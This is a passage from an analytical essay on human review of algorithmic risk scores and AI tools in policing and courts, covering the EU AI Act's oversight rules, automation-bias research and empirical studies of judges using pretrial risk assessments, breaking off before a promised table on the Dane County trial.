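In India, the High Court of Kerala went further in July 2025, when it issued a policy that forbids judges in the state's district courts to use AI tools to reach findings, orders or judgments "under any circumstances". Courts may use approved tools for tasks such as translation, but a person must verify the results, and the court must record each use and how someone checked it. A Kerala judge could not use an AI tool's score even as one reason among several, whereas the judge in Loomis could consider a score as long as it did not determine the sentence. The ban is clear,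 but if a judge privately consulted a chatbot, the record would show the breach only if the judge admitted it.

### What the EU AI Act bans and what it requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems as products and places duties on the organisations that use them. Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, states that AI may support judges' decision-making but not replace it, because the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". Karayigit and Çelikkaya's *The Use of AI in Criminal Justice* places this within a broader EU policy under which AI complements human judgment in the justice system. A recital guides interpretation but creates no duty by itself. The binding part is Annex III, which lists the uses that the Act treats as high-risk. These include tools that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. Recital 61 explains that the list does not cover purely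 administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments.

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits and characteristics. The preamble's examples of such characteristics include nationality, place of residence, level of debt and type of car. The ban does not cover a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to criminal activity.

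The word "already" means that the evidence must come before the software. A European detective who had Farrow's fingerprint from the till could use software to help assess his involvement, but could not start with a program that picked him out as a likely burglar because of his age, address and debts. The word "solely" is a problem here too, because a developer could add some facts about past offences and argue that the system no longer depends only on profiling. Annex III separately lists tools that assess the risk of reoffending on a wider basis, including past criminal behaviour, so a tool like COMPAS would probably be high-risk but lawful.

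For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to make effective human oversight possible. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to halt the system through what the European Commission's *Article 14* calls "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Under Article 26, the deployer, such as a police force, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These conditions come close to those for meaningful human involvement, but they do not mention time for review, unless that counts as support.

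Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which includes comparing a face in a camera still with a photograph database. At least two competent people must have "separately verified and confirmed" an identification before the deployer acts on it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police can therefore be exempt, even though their mistakes can lead to an arrest.

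Even where the rule applies, compliance may require little. According to the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online edition of the Act, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and automatic logs may be enough to record their checks. Two officers could arguably comply by looking at the same pair of photographs and clicking in turn. Whether a second checker catches more errors is an empirical question. Police who use the exemption must still follow Article 26(10), which forbids them to make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output of a face search made after the event. An arrest would need some other support, though the Act does not specify how much.

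### When the high-risk duties apply

The ban in Article 5(1)(d) has applied since 2 February 2025. The oversight duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including policing and the courts. Legislators attributed the postponement to late technical standards and guidance and to delays in setting up national authorities. They did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

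The duties generally apply to systems that were on the market or in use before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This transitional period covers a model of system rather than each copy, so a police force could buy a risk tool in 2029 and still have until the 2030 deadline, provided the same unchanged model was on sale before December 2027.

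The European Union also weakened a duty already in force on staff knowledge of AI. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now support the development of that knowledge, but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". For at least the next year, Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive will be more useful than the AI Act to a European suspect who wants to contest a nominal human review.

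### An officer who approves 99 outputs in 100

Suppose an officer reviews 100 software recommendations on whether to keep arrested people in custody. She spends about five seconds on each and approves 99. The table shows how each test would apply if it covered her decisions, although Loomis concerns only sentencing judges.

| Test | What the officer or her force must show | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
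| Loomis | Other factors independently support each decision | Uncertain; depends on the reasons she records |
| Article 11, read literally | A human took part | Passes |
| Article 11, read in line with SCHUFA | She did not draw strongly on the output | Probably fails |
| UK Act of 2025 | Her involvement was meaningful | Probably fails |
| Virginia statute | The responsible human was involved | Probably passes |
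| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The product allows effective oversight, and she has the competence, training, authority and support for it | The product may pass; the force may fail on support |

The 99 approvals alone do not show that she deferred to the recommendations, because she might have made the same decisions without them. Her one rejection shows only that she had the power to refuse. The five seconds are better evidence of deference, because nobody can read a custody file in that time. But she might have read the files before opening the recommendations, so an investigator would need the computer logs as well as the totals.

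A benchmark for disagreement would also help. In Loomis, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin quoted guidance from the state's corrections department that staff should be expected to disagree with a tool such as COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases. If the officer had a 10 per cent chance of rejecting each recommendation, independently of the others, the probability of one rejection or none in 100 would be:

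0.9¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 3 in 10,000, low enough to justify an investigation. It wouldn't prove she deferred, because the department's figure is an expectation about a different tool, and the right rate of disagreement depends on how often this tool is wrong.

The SCHUFA and UK tests could also lead to different results for a more careful officer. A colleague might study each file for twenty minutes, give the recommendation considerable weight and also approve 99. Under the UK test, his decisions are human because his involvement is meaningful. Under SCHUFA, they might still count as automated because he draws strongly on the output. A suspect has reason to care whether anyone reviewed the case, which the UK test shows better, and how much the software influenced the result, for which SCHUFA is the better guide.

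The consequences of failing a test also differ. If the officer's decisions count as automated, Article 11 makes them unlawful unless legislation authorises them. In Britain they would usually remain lawful, but the suspects would gain the right to an explanation of what happened and a human review.

### Can anyone enforce awareness of automation bias?

Article 14 names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They doubt it will do much good. The provider must enable reviewers to remain aware of the bias, but a company could treat this as a duty to print a warning in the manual. The officer with 100 recommendations could read and believe that warning and still approve 99 of them in seconds.

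The duty also falls partly on the wrong organisation. A provider controls the screen, the instructions and how the system presents its output, but the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect automation bias. Article 26 does not mention the bias, though Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read Articles 14 and 26 together, so that deployers share the duty for whatever they control.

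Proving automation bias is the harder problem. One wrong approval does not show it, since a reviewer can make the same mistake for other reasons. Psychologists usually establish the bias by experiment, over many decisions, and recreating a police force's working conditions for a lawsuit would be slow and expensive. A court must also have some idea of what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that legal proceedings offer no independent way to determine this, because one legal decision can be tested only through another. They expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine time stamps and the information reviewers received.

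They also see a danger that reviewers will distrust the software without good reason. The Act names the tendency to trust software too much but not this one, so a provider might encourage reviewers to reject sound advice. A suspect could then stay in custody when the software had correctly recommended release.

Article 6(3) leaves a further gap by letting providers decide for themselves that certain Annex III systems pose no significant risk and are therefore exempt from Article 14. One ground for exemption is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on such a system whatever its provider intended. The gap is smaller in criminal justice than it first appears, because the Act always treats an Annex III system as high-risk if it profiles people. A tool that scores a person's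 risk of reoffending therefore could not be exempt on this ground, but one that summarises evidence for a judge might be.

The best reply to these criticisms builds on one of Laux and Ruschemeier's own points. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a provider that never tests whether its warnings work cannot know whether its oversight is effective. On this reading, regulators could require providers and deployers to test reviewers on cases with known errors, limit workloads and keep logs, without having to prove what went on in one officer's mind. Road safety law similarly limits lorry drivers' hours without requiring proof that a particular driver was tired.

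I expect this approach to protect suspects as a group better than it protects any one of them. A regulator who found that officers missed most of the planted errors could order changes to the system, but a suspect whom one of those officers had kept in custody would still have to show that his own case deserved a different result. The approach also needs agreed testing methods. Laux and Ruschemeier want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias. Delays to those standards and other documents led legislators to postpone the duties until December 2027.

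## How a human reviewer comes to defer, and how deference is measured

Few officials deliberately let software do their job. Definitions of overreliance, or relying on a system more than is justified, differ between disciplines, but according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), they have in common that it is usually unintentional. A reviewer can start out careful and, through a series of choices that each seemed sensible, end up approving whatever the software recommends.

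### How checking declines

Suppose a police officer begins using software that drafts her reports. Two drafts in every 100 contain a serious mistake, and a careful check takes ten minutes. If she checks every draft and catches half the mistakes, she finds one in about 17 hours of checking 100 drafts. She also has a 60 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of finding nothing wrong in her first 50. Her experience makes the software look more accurate than it is, because she counts drafts as correct when she has missed their mistakes.

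More reliable software can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a research review in which Lyell and Coiera reported that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which people's early interactions with a system strongly shaped how they used it later.

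The same report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with annotations suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Correcting a draft also takes the officer extra effort, since she can accept it with a click, but to correct it she must find the right moment in the recording and rewrite the passage.

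The reviewer then shifts her attention to tasks that are not automated. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Agencies often buy these tools because their staff are overworked, so the tools tend to be used where complacency is most likely.

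Skills also fade with disuse. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about people who supervised automated factories and aircraft, explained that people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored a process for years may handle an emergency like a beginner. Early automated plants could rely on staff who had once run them by hand, but later generations would not have that experience. Likewise, a probation officer who interviewed people for twenty years before risk scores arrived may notice a score that looks wrong, while a recruit who has always had the score may not. Judges probably lose less skill, because they still assess people and arguments all day. The danger seems greater for narrow tasks that software takes over almost entirely, such as writing up an arrest.

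Bainbridge also doubted that anyone could watch a reliable machine effectively for long. Citing vigilance experiments, she wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Managers often respond by making operators keep a log, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Police officers required to tick a box marked "reviewed" could likewise do so without paying attention to what they are reviewing.

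Her most fundamental objection concerned machines that organisations install because they outperform people. If human judgment is not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why anyone should prefer it when the person and the machine disagree. She concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, apply the same irony to AI, but also cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors. The task is more realistic when the reviewer has information that the system lacks, as an officer who attended the arrest does.

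Finally, a reviewer may take a greater personal risk by overriding a tool than by following it. Suppose a judge releases Farrow despite a "high" score and he then robs someone. The file will show that she ignored a warning. If she had followed the score and jailed him unnecessarily, nobody would have found out. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results were the same, and accepting a recommendation can feel like inaction.

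This pressure does not always lead judges to follow the tool. A judge who overrides a "low" score and detains someone takes little personal risk, because the defendant cannot show that he would have stayed out of trouble. We might therefore expect judges to follow high scores more often than low ones. An overall override rate would hide that difference.

### Experiments with simulated flights

The best-known early experiments on automation bias used simulated flights. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, ran them in the 1990s with colleagues including Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes one with 80 students. Each student completed eight flights on a desktop computer, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. During the flights, 100 events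 required a response, such as pressing a button when a gauge entered its red zone.

Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid made more errors of omission, missing an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also made errors of commission. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have seen each mistake by looking at another part of the screen.

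Even so, the aided students did better overall. On average, they responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without the aid, because it helped them with the 88 events that it handled correctly. So an agency that finds automation bias among its staff can't conclude from that alone that it should switch the tool off.

On average, the students estimated that the aid's announcements and its instructions were each about 82 per cent reliable, below the actual 94 per cent. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and still followed most of its wrong instructions, so telling reviewers that a tool is imperfect may not be enough to make them check it.

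A reviewer can make an error of commission by acting before looking at the other evidence, or by looking at it and giving it too little weight. Computer logs can help detect the first kind of error because they show whether a judge opened the file, but they can't show how much weight she gave to what she read.

Professionals can also defer to automation, though we might expect them to be more careful than students with little at stake in a simulator. In one simulator study, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would not respond to such an alert that way. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices.

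### How often experts change a right answer

Pathologists may be a better comparison for judges than students using joysticks, because pathologists are experts who can examine the evidence themselves. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI estimate beside each image. The experts had limited time for half the images in each round.

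The experts performed better with AI, but the researchers recorded an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent, counting the times an expert abandoned a correct independent estimate because of wrong AI advice. The AI's figure carried almost as much weight in the final estimates as the expert's first figure. The researchers treat this as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen.

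Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied less on the AI. Experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence after seeing an output is not good evidence that she checked it. Because the AI round always came second, practice may explain part of the improvement.

Some groups defer less than others. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were similar in age and education. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The cadets were less prone to bias than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was closer to the level warranted.

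West Point teaches its cadets about AI and high-stakes decisions, which may explain the gap. If so, the result would be encouraging for police academies. But people who enter a military academy may differ from the public in other ways, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The researchers say they cannot prove that training made the difference.

No single percentage measures how readily people defer to automation. Skitka's students followed about 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, while the 7 per cent figure for the pathologists counts only correct answers that bad advice overturned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so a police force that wants to know its own rate will have to measure it.

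### Rejecting good advice and choosing which advice to follow

Reviewers can also trust a tool too little. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgment, sometimes despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

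An agency that checks only for automation bias would miss cases where a custody officer wrongly rejects a recommendation to release someone, and might even count those overrides as proof that its oversight works. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) concludes that anyone who measures how well people catch AI errors must also measure how well they leave correct output alone.

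Other reviewers follow a tool when it confirms what they already believe and ignore it otherwise. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence when the beliefs are stereotypes. They tested it with experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (2022). Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The experiments did not show that people generally followed algorithms more readily than experts.

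The pattern did not appear when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with civil servants. They ran it shortly after a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities' use of an algorithm had led to discrimination. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to the problem. This is plausible, but the experiment could not separate the scandal's effect from other differences between the civil servants and the earlier participants.

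Selective adherence can lead courts to treat groups unequally even when a score is equally accurate for each. Suppose a tool correctly rates 100 people from each of two ethnic groups as high risk. If judges detain 95 of the first group and 70 of the second, the disparity comes entirely from the judges' decisions. An auditor who saw only the average detention rate, about 83 per cent, might conclude that judges usually accept the score but sometimes use their own judgment. To find the disparity, the auditor would have to compare the two groups.

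### When review reduces errors and when it adds them

The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, defines effective oversight as human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". For a yes-or-no decision, some arithmetic shows when a reviewer has that effect on the number of errors. Suppose the tool is wrong in a share e of cases. The reviewer corrects a share d of the wrong outputs but also spoils a share f of the right ones by changing them. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then:

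final error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first part counts the tool's mistakes that the reviewer missed, and the second counts the mistakes she introduced. If the tool errs in 10 per cent of 1,000 cases, it produces 100 wrong outputs and 900 right ones. The table shows what different reviewers would do with these outputs.

| Reviewer | Tool errors left | New errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
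| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| d = 50%, f = 2% | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| d = 20%, f = 2% | 80 | 18 | 98 |
| d = 20%, f = 5% | 80 | 45 | 125 |

The second reviewer in the table corrects 20 wrong outputs but makes 18 right ones wrong, a net gain of only two. The last reviewer makes the results worse overall. Yet her 65 overrides would look like more independent oversight than the second reviewer's 38.

Review reduces the number of errors only if ed is greater than (1 − e)f, where e is the tool's error rate, d is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of right outputs she makes wrong. If the tool is wrong once in ten cases, d must be more than nine times f, because there are nine right outputs for every wrong one. This condition becomes harder to meet as the tool improves. If the tool erred in 1 per cent of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who spoiled 2 per cent of the right outputs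 would add about 20 errors, so the total would rise even if she corrected all ten of the tool's mistakes.

The formula also applies to the students in Skitka's study. Their aid failed on 12 events in 100, and they responded correctly to 5.64 of those, so d was 47 per cent. They got 4.97 of the other 88 wrong, so f was about 5.6 per cent. In total they made 11.3 errors per 100 events, compared with 12 for someone who always followed the aid, even though they had perfectly accurate instruments in front of them.

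This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which a court would not. A reviewer who prevents ten wrongful detentions and causes fifteen wrongful releases adds five errors overall, but many people would think she had done well. An agency should therefore calculate d and f separately for each kind of error. The reviewer may also be worth having for other reasons, such as giving the accused someone who can answer for the decision.

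### Noticing an error and deciding to act on it

The values of d and f depend on the reviewer's sensitivity and response bias. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates the two with signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a meaningful signal from uncertain evidence. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily she reports an error, given the evidence she perceives.

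In a simple model, every output gives the reviewer some feeling that it may be wrong. This feeling is usually, but not always, stronger for wrong outputs. She intervenes when the feeling passes a threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more errors but also spoils more correct outputs, so d and f rise together. To raise d without raising f, she needs greater sensitivity, which might come from more time or better evidence.

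The reviewer in the table with d = 20% and f = 2% shows why this distinction matters. Suppose her manager tells her to be more suspicious, and she lowers her threshold until she catches half of the wrong outputs. If her levels of suspicion for right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width, she will also spoil about 11 per cent of the right ones. Total errors will rise from 98 to about 152.

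Whatever threshold she used, she would make at least about 96 errors. To reach that minimum, she would catch only 11 of the 100 wrong outputs and leave almost everything else alone. This would look like complacency, but if she only wanted to minimise total errors, it would be the best use of poor evidence. Giving such a reviewer something useful to check would do more good than urging her to try harder. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists several obstacles to noticing relevant evidence, including badly designed screens, too little time, and lapses in attention, motivation and training.

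Langer and colleagues also apply this approach to unfair outputs, but someone must first choose a standard of fairness. In their example, which Laux and Ruschemeier retell, software that selects job applicants invites three of ten women and four of ten men to an interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which breaches a rule that the lower rate should be at least 80 per cent of the higher. A human reviewer may still judge the selection fair. Whether she has missed an error depends on whether the rule was the right standard. A court that used a risk score would face the same question if the score rated one group as high risk more often than another.

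### Why agreement does not prove deference

Agencies can easily count how often their staff agree with a tool, but staff may agree with it often without deferring to it. If a judge would release defendants in 90 per cent of cases and a tool independently recommends release in 90 per cent, they will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). They will agree more often still if both respond sensibly to the same criminal records.

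Researchers can turn the test of effective authority, which compares decisions made with and without the output, into a number:

influence = agreement when the output is shown − agreement when it is hidden

Two judges can agree with a score equally often even though it influences them to different degrees. Suppose each judge agrees with the score in 90 per cent of the cases where they can see it. When the score is hidden, the first judge's decisions still match it in 88 per cent of similar cases, and the second's in only 60 per cent. The score's influence is therefore 2 percentage points for the first judge and 30 for the second.

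Influence can be good or bad, so the next step is to separate cases where the tool was right from cases where it was wrong. The invented figures below describe a group of judges using a tool that is right in 90 per cent of cases.

| | Agreement, output hidden | Agreement, output shown | Influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool right (900 cases) | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| Tool wrong (100 cases) | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
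| All 1,000 cases | 75% | 92.5% | 17.5 points |

The judges decide 790 cases correctly without the tool's output and 885 with it, so the tool helps them. But it also makes them a weaker check on its errors. Of the 100 cases the tool gets wrong, they decide 70 correctly when they can't see its output and only 30 when they can. The tool alone would have got 900 cases right, so an agency could report that judges do better with the tool, a critic could say that the judges make the tool's results worse, and both would be correct.

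To make the comparison fair, researchers can show the output in randomly chosen cases and hide it in the rest. They can also have the same people judge the same cases twice, as Rosbach and colleagues did, provided that enough time passes for people to forget their first answers. Or they can record a decision, reveal the output, and see whether the decision changes, as Kennedy and colleagues did with estimates of risk. But people who have already committed to an answer may be less willing to change it, so this method could understate the tool's influence on officials who see its output before deciding.

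All these methods have limitations. The overall average can hide opposite reactions if some judges follow the tool and others react against it. It can also hide selective adherence unless researchers compare groups. Hiding a tool from officials who have used it for years may not restore the judgment they would have had without it, because they may have learned to decide as it does or lost the skill to decide differently. The measured influence would then be small even though the officials depended heavily on the tool.

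One important advantage of the comparison is that it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Researchers can measure how much a score influences bail decisions without ever learning what most detained defendants would have done if released. But to find out whether that influence is harmful, they need evidence of who was right, which is much easier to get for a misidentified face than for a forecast.

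## Judges with risk scores: bail and sentencing

The evidence on deference is better for bail than for most of criminal justice, because researchers have compared judges' decisions with and without a risk score in real bail cases. The judges in these studies often went against the scores, but the scores still changed some of their decisions. It is less clear that the judges knew when to ignore the scores.

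### What the judge sees

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) calculates a defendant's risk from nine facts. One is age, and the other eight concern the charge and the criminal record. These eight include earlier convictions, missed court dates and past sentences to incarceration, according to APPR's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021), a research summary from an American pretrial reform project. The formula uses neither race nor gender. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no warning about new violent crime.

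Every jurisdiction uses the same formula for the scores, but each has its own rules for turning them into a recommendation on release, bail and monitoring. According to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), the judge receives a document with the three results, the nine facts, the events in the defendant's record behind those facts, and the recommendation. She can therefore check the facts more easily than she can check how much risk her county chose to tolerate when it wrote the rules.

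The recommendation also depends on the assumption that cash bail, a deposit the defendant must pay to go free, will help. A judge who sets bail because a score is high makes the same assumption. The scores estimate what a defendant will do if the judge releases him on a promise to return, not whether bail would change what he does. Imai and colleagues point out that some defendants would stay out of trouble with or without bail, and others would be rearrested either way. Bail prevents a crime only when the defendant would be rearrested without it but not with it, and a high score cannot identify those defendants. Bail may even lead some people to offend who otherwise would not.

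### How well the scores predict

The share of correct predictions is a poor measure of a risk tool. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, about 6 per cent of defendants were later accused of a new violent crime. A tool that never predicted violence would have been right about 94 per cent of the time without helping the judge identify which defendants posed a higher risk.

Researchers therefore often use the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who later reoffended (or missed court) than to a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, that found values from 0.64 to 0.73. At 0.70, the tool ranks seven in ten such pairs correctly. Another review found values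 from 0.57 to 0.75 for sentencing tools in studies of more than 500 people.

DeMichele et al. (2020), in *Public safety assessment*, tested the PSA on 164,597 cases in Kentucky and found its accuracy in line with what the field generally accepts. The relationship between the score for missing court and whether defendants later did so varied by race, though the researchers concluded that the differences did not lead to disparate impact.

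AUC measures only whether a tool ranks people correctly. A tool could rank people well and still overstate everyone's risk, so researchers must also compare predicted rates with actual ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few studies report this comparison. They also have more confidence in studies of missed court dates than in studies of reoffending, because the police never learn of many crimes, and arrests depend partly on where the police are looking.

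A tool that works in one place may also fail in another. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reported that Dane County defendants with high risk scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. ("DMF" stands for Decision Making Framework, the local rules that produce the recommendation.) A judge there had good reason to give the score little weight, but could not have learned this from the printout.

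### Laboratory experiments

Experiments outside court suggest that people respond only slightly to risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in which participants changed their predictions in 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

That figure probably understates the influence of the advice, because it includes cases where the participant's first prediction already matched the advice. A fairer measure is how often participants changed their prediction when they disagreed with the advice. If they disagreed in 30 per cent of cases, for instance, and every change was towards the advice, they would have changed their prediction in nearly a quarter of those disagreements.

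Green and Chen (2019) compared people who received algorithmic advice with a control group that did not. The advice made predictions more accurate, but the people who received it still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, but its effect differed by race when the defendant was high risk.

Participants in these experiments were members of the public who read short descriptions, heard no lawyers and made decisions that could not send anyone to jail. The police and legal professionals whom Kennedy and colleagues tested also judged cases on paper, and most of them gave the advice less than half the weight. The results are consistent, but they cannot show what a judge will do with forty cases to get through and the prospect of any mistake being reported in a newspaper.

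### Kentucky and Virginia

Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* examines how judges responded after Kentucky made pretrial risk assessment compulsory. According to The Intercept's (2020) account of her results, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, with a larger effect for those the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of this increase had disappeared. Stevenson told the magazine that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

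Research on automation complacency would lead us to expect the opposite. The judges may have learned that the scores were not very informative, or they may have preferred their old habits. The release figures fit both explanations. A before-and-after comparison also cannot fully separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes in Kentucky's courts over the same years.

Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* describes a 2019 finding that, among defendants the tool rated moderate risk, judges were more likely to ignore a recommendation of release if the defendant was Black. The article quotes Stevenson's explanation that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for a white defendant and higher risk for a Black one. If so, judges adhered to the tool selectively, following its advice when it fitted a stereotype.

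From 2003, Virginia used a risk tool at sentencing to identify low-risk offenders for diversion, a punishment other than prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) examined Virginia and Kentucky and concluded that the effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a later paper by the same economists found that Virginia's judges often departed from the tool's advice and that the tool's influence declined over time, as also happened in Kentucky.

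In Virginia, a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all helped predict whether the judge would depart from the advice. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences. Black defendants received longer sentences, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think may reflect bias.

The lenient departures are harder to call mistakes. Youth raises a person's statistical risk of reoffending, but many judges also regard it as a reason for mercy. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than his risk score suggests may understand the risk and think something else matters more.

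Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's advice on diversion. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. These results are tentative because Stevenson and Doleac, unlike Kleinberg and colleagues, did not check the assumption that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

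Results elsewhere have varied widely. According to an opinion article in The Hill, risk assessment contributed to a dramatic fall in pretrial detention in New Jersey, but detention rose in Lucas County, Ohio, after the county adopted it. The research organisation MDRC studied the cases of more than 60,000 people in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release* reports that the county used less money bail, with no increase in missed court dates or new crime. Arnold Ventures is the foundation that paid for the PSA's development. The county also trained its judges and changed other policies, so the score may account for only part of these results.

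Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a meta-analysis of 22 such studies that found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration. They call the reduction small, but if 40 per cent of defendants would otherwise have gone to jail, an odds ratio of 0.63 would lower that to about 30 per cent. The better reason to doubt the finding is that more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias.

### Which judges override well

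An override can improve on a score if the judge has relevant information that the tool lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) tried to find out which judges' overrides did so. They studied 62 judges in a court system that assigned cases at random, so each judge received a similar mix of defendants and differences in their results probably came from the judges themselves.

Some of the judges did better than the algorithm. To learn why, the researchers collected facts from the case files that the algorithm had not used, such as aggravating circumstances, where the defendant lived and what a pretrial officer had recommended. They then trained a model to predict each judge's decisions. The extra facts improved its predictions for the better judges but not for the worse ones, which suggests that the better judges used them more consistently.

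Both groups also considered information beyond the score, but only the better judges found something useful. They were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although the address was a weak predictor of whether they would miss court or reoffend.

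This evidence is suggestive at best because it covers only 62 judges, but it gives a real example of why a count of overrides is a poor measure of oversight.

A judge who ignores the score has not necessarily weighed the whole case, and may well be deferring to the prosecutor instead. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of American bail hearings by Ebbesen and Konecni, who found that judges claimed to consider many factors but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a simple rule using only two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants.

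### The Dane County trial

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial that Harvard's Access to Justice Lab and the local authorities ran in Dane County from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the design in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated a PSA score for every defendant. The judge received the printout only if the case number was even. In every case she had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers could tell her about the defendant's job, family and ties to the area.

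Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The PSA produced a recommendation in every case, even when the judge could not see it, so the researchers could measure how often her decisions matched it with and without the printout. The table uses their published counts.

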